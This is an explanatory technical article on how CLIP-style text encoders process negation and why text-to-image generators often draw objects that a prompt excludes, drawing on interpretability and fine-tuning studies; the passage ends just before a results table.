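# How CLIP-style text encoders represent negation, and why image generators often draw what a prompt excludes

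## From prompt to picture: what a CLIP text encoder gives an image generator

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Given the prompt "a man without glasses", it often draws a man wearing glasses. *Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows that bread also turns up in pictures for "a bakery without bread", although generators reliably leave bread out of a room, where nobody expects it.

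A network called the text encoder converts the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers). The generator, a separate network that draws the picture, works from those vectors and never receives the words themselves. In the Stable Diffusion family and many other systems, at least one text encoder comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model OpenAI published in 2021 for matching captions with images, or from a copy of its design. So the word "without" can affect the picture only if it changes the vectors and the generator responds to that change.

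### From words to 77 vectors

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP's text encoder. A tokenizer puts the prompt into lower case and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 49,152. It then adds a start token at the beginning and an end-of-text (EOT) token at the end. Common words usually get one token each, so "a man without glasses" becomes six tokens: the start token, "a", "man", "without", "glasses" and the EOT token. Each token starts with a vector that depends only on its identity and position. A 12-layer transformer then revises these vectors. In each layer, an operation called self-attention mixes information from some tokens' vectors into others.

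A causal mask limits this mixing, so each token's vector can take in information only from that token and earlier ones. Radford and colleagues used the mask to keep the option of starting from a pre-trained language model or adding language modelling as a second task, both of which they left for later work. The vector for "man" is identical in "a man without glasses" and "a man with glasses", because the prompts do not differ until after that word. The negation can affect only the vectors for "without" and the tokens after it.

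The EOT follows every word of the prompt, so its vector can draw on all of them, and CLIP uses that vector as a summary of the prompt. The encoder takes the EOT's vector from the top layer, normalises it and multiplies it by a learned matrix. The result is the pooled embedding, the single vector that CLIP compares with an image.

Padding tokens follow the EOT and bring every prompt to the same length. Radford and colleagues give the maximum as 76 tokens, but the encoders in image generators use 77 positions, so the six-token example needs 71 padding tokens. Language models normally mask padding so that it has no effect, but *Padding Tone* (2025) stresses that image generators can use it like any other token, so it matters what the EOT and padding vectors contain.

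### What CLIP's training rewards

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts collected from the internet. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector of the same length as the pooled embedding, and training adjusts both encoders together until the two vectors of a matching pair point in nearly the same direction. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

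$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction. Suppose, in two dimensions, that a picture of a man with glasses has the vector (3, 4), the caption "a man with glasses" has (4, 3), and the caption "a bowl of soup" has (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The picture and its caption have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing by the product of their lengths, 25, gives a similarity of 0.96. The picture and the soup caption have a dot product of 12 − 12 = 0, so their similarity is 0. Real pooled embeddings have hundreds of dimensions (768 for the encoder in the first Stable Diffusion models), but the arithmetic is the same.

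Training proceeds in batches of *N* pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image *i* and text *j*. A batch gives *N* × *N* similarities, of which *N* belong to true pairs, and the contrastive objective is to make each true pair stand out in its row and in its column:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

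The first term measures how well the model picks out the text that belongs to image *i* from the *N* texts, and the second measures how well it picks out the image that belongs to text *i* from the *N* images. The learned temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 with two candidate texts. At the starting temperature of 0.07, the more similar text gets a probability of about 67%. Radford and colleagues let the temperature fall as far as 0.01, where the same gap of 0.05 gives over 99%. A small difference in angle can therefore be enough for a correct match, provided that it favors the right text.

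Before adopting this objective, the team tried a network that predicted each caption word by word. It learned to recognise the categories of a standard image collection three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted only which words occur, regardless of order. Switching that baseline to the contrastive task made learning another four times as efficient. Matching whole texts to images is easier than reproducing the exact words, but it is worse for learning negation, because a word matters to the loss only if it helps distinguish the true caption from the others in the batch, which held 32,768 pairs.

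### Which vectors each generator reads

The name "CLIP text encoder" covers several arrangements, and a finding about one does not automatically carry over to another.

Stable Diffusion 1.x is the simplest case. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* specifies a fixed, pre-trained text encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14 (the name describes the image encoder it was trained with) and states that the "non-pooled output" goes to the generator. That output is the full sequence of 77 token embeddings with 768 numbers each. "Fixed" means that training the generator did not change the encoder, so the encoder learned how to handle "without" only from matching captions with images. Stable Diffusion 1.x does not use the pooled embedding, which is the vector that much of the research on CLIP and negation measures, since CLIP uses it for matching. However, one of the 77 embeddings is closely related to it,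 because it is the EOT's vector before the final multiplication.

SDXL, the 2023 successor, has two text encoders, CLIP's and a larger one from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The model joins the vectors from the next-to-last layer of each encoder end to end, which gives 2,048 numbers per token, and also uses the OpenCLIP encoder's pooled embedding (Podell, English and colleagues, *SDXL*, 2023).

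Stable Diffusion 3 keeps this pair and adds T5-XXL, a Google language model trained only on text. According to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the generator receives 77 CLIP vectors followed by 77 T5 vectors as one sequence of 154. It receives the pooled embeddings of both CLIP encoders through a separate input, along with a signal for how much noise remains in the picture.

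Black Forest Labs has not published an official technical paper on FLUX.1. The best account is Greenberg's *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025), which reconstructs the architecture from the source code. T5 supplies all the token embeddings, while CLIP supplies only its pooled embedding, which the generator adds to the vectors for the noise level and the guidance strength. Hugging Face's *Flux* documentation names the same two encoders.

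| Generator | Text encoders | Token embeddings | Pooled embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP | none |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | OpenCLIP ViT-H | OpenCLIP | none |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | both, joined | OpenCLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | the SDXL pair and T5-XXL | CLIP, OpenCLIP and T5 | CLIP and OpenCLIP |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP ViT-L/14, T5-XXL | T5 | CLIP |
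| FLUX.2 | Mistral 3, or Qwen3 in the "klein" variants | language model | none |

The case for adding T5 dates to *eDiff-I* (2022), a generator that could run on either encoder alone. With CLIP alone, it usually drew the right main object but was weak on composition and counting. With T5 alone, the composition improved but objects such as dog breeds got worse. T5's encoder also has no causal mask, so its vector for "man" can reflect a "without" that comes later.

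Adding a T5 encoder has not cured the problem with exclusions. Park and colleagues scored pictures from 0 to 1 with TIFA, which has a question-answering model answer questions about each picture. On prompts with "without", Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.17, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 both scored 0.25, and SDXL, which has no T5, scored 0.41. These four systems differ in much besides their encoders, so the ranking is weak evidence of which encoder is best. But the CLIP encoder is probably not the whole explanation, because FLUX.1 still fails often. It gets only a single vector from CLIP, of a kind that the Stable Diffusion 3 paper describes as holding only coarse information about the text.

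More recent systems have dropped CLIP. Hugging Face's *Flux2* documentation lists one text encoder per model, a general language model, and Flux2 takes the prompt's vectors from several of that model's layers. Flux2 also offers "caption upsampling", which rewrites the prompt before encoding. FLUX.3 Image Klein, which was added to Hugging Face's diffusers library in October 2026 according to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), has a built-in component that expands short requests into detailed captions. In such systems, the encoder may not receive the user's original wording, including words like "without".

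### Denoising and cross-attention

Stable Diffusion follows the design of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder compresses each training picture into a small grid of numbers, the latent. Training mixes random noise ε into the latent, at a strength that depends on a step number *t*, and adjusts the generator to predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$ and the token embeddings *c*:

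$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

To make a picture, the system starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each of several dozen steps, and decodes the final latent into pixels. (Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's fixed text encoder in place of the one Rombach and colleagues trained along with the generator.) FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 predict a direction from noise towards picture instead of the noise, but the step-by-step loop is similar. The early steps matter most for what appears. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 settles the overall shapes in the first steps and fills in textures later, and that the prompt has most of its influence early on.

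The prompt enters at every step through cross-attention. For each region of the latent, a cross-attention layer computes a query vector from the region's current features $\varphi(z_t)$. For each token it computes a key and a value from the token embedding. With learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$,

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c,\qquad \mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

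where *d* is the length of a query. The product $QK^{\top}$ gives every pair of region and token a score. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum over all tokens, so that each region's weights add up to 1. The region then receives the average of the value vectors under those weights.

Attention weights cannot be negative. If three tokens score 2, 1 and −3 for some region, their weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. A strongly negative score reduces a token's contribution to almost nothing but cannot reverse it. Cross-attention therefore has no operation that subtracts "glasses" from a face because the word follows "without". Exclusion is still possible. The vector for "glasses" may already differ after "without", so that its value vector, which can contain negative numbers, pushes the picture elsewhere. The region might also give the word hardly any weight.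 Either way, the encoder must have marked the negation in the vectors in a form that the generator learned to respond to.

Yi and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the start token receives, on average, more than 0.9 of the attention weight. Because of the causal mask, its vector is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the prompt. Since the weights add up to 1, the words, the EOT and the padding share less than 0.1 on average.

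Cross-attention also leaves the token embeddings unchanged throughout denoising. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 instead use joint attention, which processes text and image vectors as one sequence and updates both at each layer. Their generators can therefore keep processing the relation between "without" and "glasses" after the text encoder has finished, although the attention weights are still never negative.

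### Negated prompts and negative prompts

A negated prompt is an ordinary prompt that contains a negation, such as "a man without glasses". The encoder processes it like any other text, and the resulting vectors have to preserve the exclusion.

A negative prompt is a separate input. The user writes "a man" in the prompt and "glasses" in the negative prompt, and the system encodes the two texts independently. The negative prompt then enters the sampling formula with a minus sign. Because it contains only the word "glasses", the encoder has no negation to interpret, and the exclusion happens in the formula. A negative prompt that works is therefore not evidence that the encoder represents "without" correctly.

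Not all image-generation software accepts a separate negative prompt. Hugging Face's FLUX.1 pipeline does, but its main FLUX.2 pipeline doesn't list one as an input, so users have to put exclusions in the prompt itself.

### Linear probes and causal tracing

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal vectors to test whether it can read information from them, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trains classifiers on the text vectors inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 to detect whether a requested object is missing from the picture. The classifiers do well on the vectors from T5 and poorly on those from CLIP.

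A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Causal tracing tests whether it does by copying an internal vector from one run into another and observing how the output changes. When Yi and colleagues replaced one prompt's EOT vector with another's, the pictures tended to follow the prompt that supplied the new vector.

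## Where in the encoder the word "no" is processed

In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) used causal tracing to follow the word "no" through the text encoder. They copied internal vectors one at a time from a negated sentence into its affirmative counterpart and measured how much this changed CLIP's score for the match between the sentence and a photograph. They did not use an image generator, so the results concern the pooled embedding.

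Each layer of the traced encoder has eight attention heads, which are self-attention operations that run in parallel with separate weights. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses a wider CLIP encoder with the same number of layers.

### The VALSE existence task

The test sentences come from *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text. *VALSE* turned "how many" questions about photographs into pairs of sentences, a true caption and a false foil. If the answer to "How many animals are shown?" was 0, the caption was "There are no animals shown" and the foil was "There are animals shown". If the answer was one or more, the two were swapped. Human annotators checked 534 candidates, and 505 image-caption-foil triples remained.

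A model passes an item if it scores the photograph as more similar to the caption than to the foil, so guessing gives 50%. CLIP scored 66.9%, and the best model in the comparison, ViLBERT 12-in-1, scored 95.6%. GPT-1, a text-only language model that picked the more probable sentence, scored 61.8%. Some items can therefore be solved from the wording alone, and CLIP's lead over GPT-1 is only about five points.

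Tracing needs two sentences with the same number of tokens, so Quantmeyer and colleagues added "some" to plain plurals, creating pairs such as "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". They dropped 15 items that did not fit the pattern, leaving 490. CLIP's accuracy hardly changed, falling from 0.691 to 0.686.

### Swapping one activation

Write $S_c$ for the image's similarity with the caption and $S_f$ for its similarity with the foil, both after CLIP's temperature scaling. The classification score is the difference:

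$$d=S_c-S_f$$

CLIP is right when *d* is positive. When *d* is 1, CLIP gives the caption a probability of about 73% if the two sentences are the only options.

Take an item with the negation in the foil. The encoder processes the foil, and the experimenter stores the vector at every layer and position. The encoder then processes the affirmative caption, but the experimenter overwrites a single vector, for example the one for "some" after layer 3, with the stored vector for "no". The remaining layers run as usual and produce a new similarity, $S_c^{*}$. The causal tracing effect (CTE) of layer *l* and position *p* is the share of the original difference that this one swap restores:

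$$\mathrm{CTE}(l,p)=\frac{d^{*}}{d},\qquad d^{*}=S_c-S_c^{*}$$

Suppose a photograph of giraffes scores 27.0 with "There are some giraffes" and 25.0 with "There are no giraffes", so *d* is 2.0. If the affirmative sentence scores 25.62 after the swap, *d*\* is 1.38 and the effect is 1.38 / 2.0 = 0.69. That one vector accounts for 69% of the difference between the two sentences. When the negation is in the caption, vectors from the caption replace those in the foil.

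### The route from "no" to the end of the sentence

The table gives average effects that Quantmeyer and colleagues measured. The first number in each cell is for items whose foil contains the negation, and the second is for items whose caption contains it.

| Position | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.69 / 0.48 | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
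| noun (first token) | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.15 / 0.44 | 0.17 / 0.60 | 0.09 / 0.40 | 0.03 / 0.30 | 0.02 / 0.14 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| full stop | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.29 / 0.45 | 0.19 / 0.41 | 0.09 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| EOT | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / −0.02 | 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The values at layers 0 and 12 follow from the set-up, so the findings come from the layers between them. At layer 0 the sentences differ in one word, so swapping that word's vector turns one sentence into the other. At layer 12 only the EOT token's vector enters the pooled embedding.

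When the negation is in the foil, most of the effect stays at "no" through layer 3. At layer 4, the effect drops sharply at "no" and rises at the last two positions, the full stop and the EOT. These two positions matter about equally through layer 7, and the EOT dominates from layer 8. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) could also tell negated captions from affirmative ones at layer 4, with at least 99% accuracy, using a linear probe on the EOT's vector.

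When the negation is in the caption, the noun has a much larger effect. Its effect nearly equals that of "no" at layer 3 and exceeds that of every other position at layer 4. The EOT's effect becomes clearly the largest only at layer 9. Quantmeyer and colleagues speculate that confirming an absence means searching the whole image for the noun, which might require deeper processing of that word. But the text encoder never receives the image, so it processes "There are no giraffes" the same way whether or not that sentence is the caption. The difference must come from the particular sentences in each half of the data, or from how the photographs' vectors line up with the altered text vector.

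In the middle layers, no single position restores more than 0.60 of the difference. Quantmeyer and colleagues infer that the encoder combines several positions there, but they changed only one position at a time, so they did not test this directly.

The study gives only limited evidence about image prompts. Every sentence it tested follows the pattern "There is/are no ...", and the full stop carries much of the signal in the middle layers. Most image prompts have no full stop. In "a man without glasses", the word before the EOT is "glasses", so the signal would need a different route. The study did not test prompts with "without". The zeros at layer 12 mean only that the pooled embedding does not use those positions, but Stable Diffusion 1.x also uses the final vectors for "no" and the noun, which may still carry the negation.

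Tracing that uses the generated picture as its outcome finds different locations for objects. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, added noise to the input vectors of the words that name a prompt's subject, then restored the encoder's internal vectors one at a time. In Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, only one location brought the content back into the picture: the first self-attention layer, at the subject's last token. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) found such a single location only in generators that use a CLIP encoder on its own, which excludes SDXL. Basu and colleagues traced objects, styles, colors and actions but not negation, so the comparison with "no" is rough. Still, it suggests that the encoder represents an object at its noun's position almost immediately,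 while information from "no" has to pass through several more layers and positions to affect the result.

### Maps of the clear successes

The effects in the table come only from the 153 of 490 items (31%) that CLIP got clearly right, with *d* above 1. The negation was in the foil for 81 of these and in the caption for 72. Another 295 items had a *d* between −1 and 1, and 42 had a *d* below −1. The method requires this selection because dividing by a *d* close to zero gives meaningless ratios, and where CLIP fails there is no correct effect to restore.

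The maps show how the signal travels when the negation has the right effect, but not what goes wrong when it doesn't. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced negation in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In both, attention carries "not" to the negated word, and middle layers build a vector for the combined meaning, so that "not gas" promotes words such as "solid". Attention in later layers then pushes the answer back towards the one the model would give without "not". Switching off that late attention raised Mistral's accuracy on negated prompts from 45.2% to 65.9%. If CLIP's late layers did something similar, maps made from cases where negation worked could easily miss it.

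Some of CLIP's failures probably have little to do with language. CLIP does better at rejecting "There are no giraffes" when the giraffes in the photograph are large. Among items whose photograph shows the named object, Quantmeyer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between the object's size in the image and the classification score. When they kept only items in which the object filled at least a tenth of the image, accuracy rose to 0.85.

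### Heads that attend to "no"

Quantmeyer and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that might move the signal. For each head, they measured how much more attention each position gives to "no" than to "some" or "a" in the affirmative sentence. They then averaged the largest difference for each item over the data. About 8% of the 96 heads scored above 0.1, most of them in the early layers. The strongest, head 2 in layer 4, scored 0.38 with the negation in the foil and 0.39 with it in the caption. Most of that attention comes from the full stop, which is consistent with the jump in the full stop's tracing effect at the same layer.

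The selective heads were again mostly in layers 1 to 4 when tested on 554 sentences from a text collection called CANNOT, which are more varied than the VALSE sentences. One example is "Medical organizations recommend no alcohol during pregnancy for this reason". Head 2 in layer 4 had the second-highest score, 0.21, behind a head in layer 2 with 0.26. The CANNOT sentences have no photographs to trace against, so this check covers only attention.

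Attention to "no" does not predict whether CLIP answers correctly. The heads behave similarly on correct, ambiguous and incorrect items, and none of the selective heads had a correlation as high as 0.2 with the classification score. The errors must therefore come from how the transferred signal affects the final embedding, or from how that embedding compares with the image's, rather than from these heads skipping the word.

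Quantmeyer and colleagues did not switch off head 2, so their only evidence linking it to the transfer at layer 4 is that the two occur in the same place. Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, switched off heads one by one in a CLIP model for chest X-rays. But they used only one prompt, "No evidence of pleural effusion", and one image, and measured the change in overall similarity, so their result cannot distinguish a head that processes "no" from one that processes "effusion".

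### Training one layer at a time

In *Omni-NegCLIP*, Xu (2026) tested which layers of CLIP ViT-B/32's text encoder learn negation best, using two kinds of negation. In presence-based negation, a caption falsely denies something the image shows. In absence-based negation, it correctly denies something plausible that is missing from the image. For each of the encoder's 12 layers, Xu trained only that layer and the final projection matrix, with a separate run for each kind of negation. Training an early layer gave clearly higher accuracy than training a late one for both kinds.

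Omni-NegCLIP therefore trains the first six layers and the projection. For presence-based negation, it adds the negated captions to the wrong answers in CLIP's image-to-text loss, keeps the usual text-to-image loss, and compares each image *I* directly with its true caption *C* and the negated caption *C′*:

$$L=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{S(I_i,C_i)}}{e^{S(I_i,C_i)}+e^{S(I_i,C'_i)}}$$

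Here *B* is the number of items in the batch and *S* is again the scaled similarity. For absence-based negation, both captions are true, so CLIP's ordinary loss pulls the image towards each of them. A further term keeps the two captions from merging into one vector:

$$L=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\max\left(0,\;S(C_i,C'_i)+m\right)$$

With *m* set to 0.9, the penalty stops only when the captions' scaled similarity falls to −0.9. Each training step sums the objectives for the two kinds of negation.

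On CC-Neg, which tests presence-based negation, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 99.6%, but the training set included 188,246 examples from the same collection, so the test used familiar patterns. On NegRefCOCOg, which tests absence-based negation by having the model choose between two images, accuracy rose only from 57.7% to 64.6%.

The evidence for stopping at layer 6 is weak. Training all 12 layers gave 99.5% and 63.2%, and training only the first four gave 99.6% and 63.0%. The NegRefCOCOg scores, the second in each pair, are consistent with a test of 440 items, on which training six layers would give six more correct answers than training all 12. The one-layer runs better support the claim about early layers.

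Xu's explanation is that the encoder must work out which word a negation applies to, and that the early layers hold more grammatical information. The source is *Seeing Syntax* (Dumpala, Arps and colleagues, 2024), which trained a probe to rebuild each sentence's grammatical tree from the encoder's vectors. On CLIP, the probe attached words to the right partner with the right label in 33.0% of cases at layer 0, 26.3% at layer 6 and 17.3% at layer 12. But layer 0 comes before any self-attention, so its vectors cannot record which noun a "no" belongs to. The falling scores show that grammatical information fades in later layers, but they don't show that early layers work out which word a negation applies to.

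At layer 6, the probe correctly labelled 95.1% of determiners (words such as "the", "a" and the "no" in "no giraffes") but attached only 18.1% to the right word, compared with 84.0% for RoBERTa, a language model trained only on text. If "no" behaves like other determiners, it is easy to detect in CLIP's vectors, but the word it applies to is hard to identify.

Xu's result and the tracing both point to the early layers, but tracing locates the signal in an existing encoder, while Xu's test locates where new training helps most. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared causal tracing with editing on 652 facts in the language model GPT-J. At layer 6, the tracing effect and editing success had a slight negative correlation (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to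 94.8%.

The traced route offers one possible reason for Xu's result. Training layer 2 can change the vector for "no" before layer 4 passes the signal on, and ten more layers can build on the change. By layer 10, the vector for "no" has almost no influence, so training there must work mainly through the EOT's vector, where the negation has already mixed with the rest of the sentence. But early layers might have the same advantage in learning many other things. Xu ran the layer-by-layer test only on negation, so the result cannot show that early layers are especially suited to learning negation.

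## A direction for negation, and what it can and cannot show

Causal tracing examines the difference between one negated sentence and its affirmative counterpart, so it does not show whether "no giraffes" and "no people" change the vectors in the same way. If they do, the embedding space has a negation direction, along which negated sentences differ from their affirmative versions regardless of topic. Two studies from 2026 found such a direction, one by training a linear probe on the encoder's internal vectors and the other by subtracting one final embedding from another.

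### The probe on the end-of-text token

Sammani and colleagues took 4,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and had a language model write a negated version of each, varying the wording so that a classifier trained on them would not learn a single style of negation. They ran both sets through CLIP and saved the EOT's vector *h* after every layer. For each layer, they trained a classifier that computes the dot product of *h* with a learned weight vector *W* and calls the caption negated if the result is high enough. The direction of *W* is the negation direction for that layer.

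At layer 4, the classifier was right on at least 99% of held-out captions in all three CLIP models, including ViT-L/14, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1.x uses. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier was less accurate at early and late layers than at the middle ones.

In Quantmeyer and colleagues' causal tracing, however, the EOT's vector at layer 4 restored on average less than a fifth of the difference in score. Negation can therefore be read almost perfectly from a vector that accounts for only a small part of its effect on the score.

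CLIP's behavior shows the same gap. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on matching a photograph to one of four captions. CLIP chose correctly 69.1% of the time when the right caption was affirmative, but only 6.8% when it contained nothing but a negation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Language models have a milder version of the problem. Zhou and colleagues could decode "not" almost perfectly from the negated phrase's vector by layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, yet the model favored the right answer on only 50.5% of negated prompts.

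### The difference vector

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, worked with the pooled embedding. Write *g*(*T*) for the pooled embedding of a text *T*, scaled to length 1. For each concept X, such as "cat", they computed

$$\Delta_X=g(\text{“not X”})-g(\text{“X”})$$

The average length of this difference vector is 0.31. That sounds like a sizeable change, but for two vectors *u* and *v* of length 1,

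$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\cos(u,v),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \cos(u,v)=1-\frac{0.31^2}{2}\approx 0.95$$

The embeddings of "cat" and "not cat" therefore point in nearly the same direction, about 18 degrees apart. Quantmeyer and colleagues found that affirmative and negated embeddings are more similar in longer sentences, so the angle is probably smaller in a full-length prompt.

The difference vectors for different concepts have an average cosine of 0.62 with each other, while random vectors in a space this large would have cosines within a few hundredths of zero. This average means that one shared direction accounts for roughly 62% of the squared length of a typical difference vector, and the rest varies with the concept.

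To test whether the vectors point the right way, Alshehri and colleagues scored COCO photographs by their dot product with Δ. The average score was −0.017 for photographs that show X and +0.008 for those that don't. The AUC was 0.70, meaning a random photograph without X outscored a random one with X 70% of the time. "Not" shifts scores in the right direction, but too little to offset the advantage that photographs of X get from the word "X".

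Part of that 0.70 comes from the geometry of unit-length vectors. Since both embeddings have length 1, the dot product of Δ with *g*("X") is cos(*u*, *v*) − 1, or about −0.05, and it would be negative for any change of wording. For example, "blurry cat" minus "cat" also points slightly away from "cat", and so slightly away from photographs of cats. Alshehri and colleagues also tested the residual, which is the part of the negated embedding perpendicular to *g*("X") and so excludes this contribution. Its average AUC over 77 concepts was 0.65, so most of the effect remains.

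They compared each concept's residual with 1,000 random directions that were also perpendicular to *g*("X"). The random directions averaged 0.50 at separating the photographs, as expected, but their scores varied a lot. On average, the real residual beat only about 80% of them (z = 1.2), so the evidence for a real negation signal comes from the average over many concepts rather than from any single one.

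The most informative control swaps residuals between concepts, for example using the residual from "not a dog" to separate photographs with and without cats. Swapping lowered the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.51, almost to chance, even though the residuals are about as similar to each other as the difference vectors are, with an average cosine of 0.65. This suggests that the part the residuals share contributes little to the separation.

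Alshehri and colleagues conclude that "not" contributes a consistent and correctly aligned direction. However, their control suggests that the consistent part of the signal and the correctly aligned part are different. The consistent part hardly helps to tell which photographs lack cats, and the part that does help is specific to "cat" and doesn't transfer to "dog".

### Detecting "not" without knowing what it negates

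A simple model shows how a probe can be perfect and still miss the meaning. Suppose the EOT's vector were just a sum of the things a prompt mentions, plus a fixed vector *n* whenever it contains a negation. Then "a cat but no dog" and "a dog but no cat" would both give

$$h=x_{\text{cat}}+x_{\text{dog}}+n$$

A probe for *n* would classify every caption correctly. But the two prompts would have identical vectors, so no generator could determine from them which animal to leave out. One shared direction can mark that something is excluded, but what is excluded has to be encoded elsewhere in the vector.

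Zhou and colleagues make the same argument about language models, that "not" can go with any concept and so does not help determine an answer until the model combines it with one. They found signs of a combined vector in the middle layers for more than 80% of their examples. Neither CLIP study includes a comparable test.

ConCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained on negated captions, behaves much like the simple model. Sammani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it maps all negated captions to the same point, whatever they negate, and they found in their own tests that it returned pictures unrelated to the query. Negation would be very easy to detect in such an encoder. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Know-Thy-Not* that training on contrasting captions carries this risk in general, because it can teach an encoder a generic offset for negation instead of teaching it to reject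 the particular concept.

Ordinary CLIP has not collapsed in this way, and the exchange test shows that its embedding of "not a cat" contains something specific to cats. But that test used prompts with only one concept to negate. A harder test would train a probe on captions that mention two objects and exclude one, then have it pick the excluded object in captions with pairs it has not seen. Neither study reports such a test. Pokhrel and colleagues give an example of why it matters. A detector of negation should give the same answer for "a room with no skier" and "a skier not looking at the camera", although the first excludes a skier and the second requires one.

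Some correction methods use a separate tool, rather than CLIP's vectors, to find the excluded concept. Pokhrel and colleagues trained a small text model for this, Kim and colleagues use a grammar parser, and Alshehri and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini. They may have chosen these tools only for convenience, so the choice isn't evidence that CLIP's vectors lack the information. *Not Just What's There* (2026) trained an add-on module for CLIP to set how strongly a caption should push away its negated content, and the module assigned higher values to "no" than to "may not be". These values also describe the negation rather than the concept it excludes.

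The 99% may also not reflect negation at all. People wrote the original COCO captions, and a language model wrote the negated ones. The two sets may differ in length, punctuation and style, and a probe can use any of these. A fair comparison would have the same language model paraphrase the originals without negating them, and would match the number of tokens, as Quantmeyer and colleagues did for their tracing. Sammani and colleagues report neither control. Length could also affect the difference vector. "Not X" is longer than "X", so its EOT comes later, and this alone could produce part of the shared direction. Subtracting "some X" from "no X" would remove the difference in length.

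The probe probably still detects mainly negation words, since they are the one feature that every altered caption was meant to have. Two further tests would help show whether it detects a representation of negation or only the words. One is to train the probe on captions with "no" and "not" and test it on captions with "without" or "lacking". The other is to test it on double negation. A chair that "is not missing" is present, so a probe that detects meaning should class the caption as affirmative. Alshehri and colleagues included 100 double negations among 450 pairs of logically equivalent captions, and CLIP gave the two captions different scores in 90% of all the pairs. But they counted any difference above 0.001, and most of the pairs only swapped the order of two objects, so the result shows that CLIP is sensitive to wording but not how the encoder treats "not missing".

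### Steering along the direction

To test whether the direction affects what CLIP does, Sammani and colleagues pushed the EOT's vector along it at every layer of the text encoder:

$$h\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,W\lVert h\rVert$$

Here *W* is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and multiplying by ‖*h*‖ makes the push proportional to the length of *h*. They set α to 0.13. If *h* starts perpendicular to *W*, one step turns it by about 8.5 degrees. The encoder has 12 layers, so the pushes can add up to a large change.

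They tested this on SimpleNeg, a set of 900 short search queries written by a language model with human help, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". CLIP ranks 25,000 COCO photographs for each query. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, then judges whether the results match the rest of the query and whether they contain the excluded object. A photograph counts as correct only if it matches the rest of the query and does not contain the excluded object. Top-1 is the share of queries whose first result is correct, and top-5 is the share with at least one correct result among the first five. The table gives both measures for three sizes of Qwen3-VL (32, 8 and 4 billion parameters).

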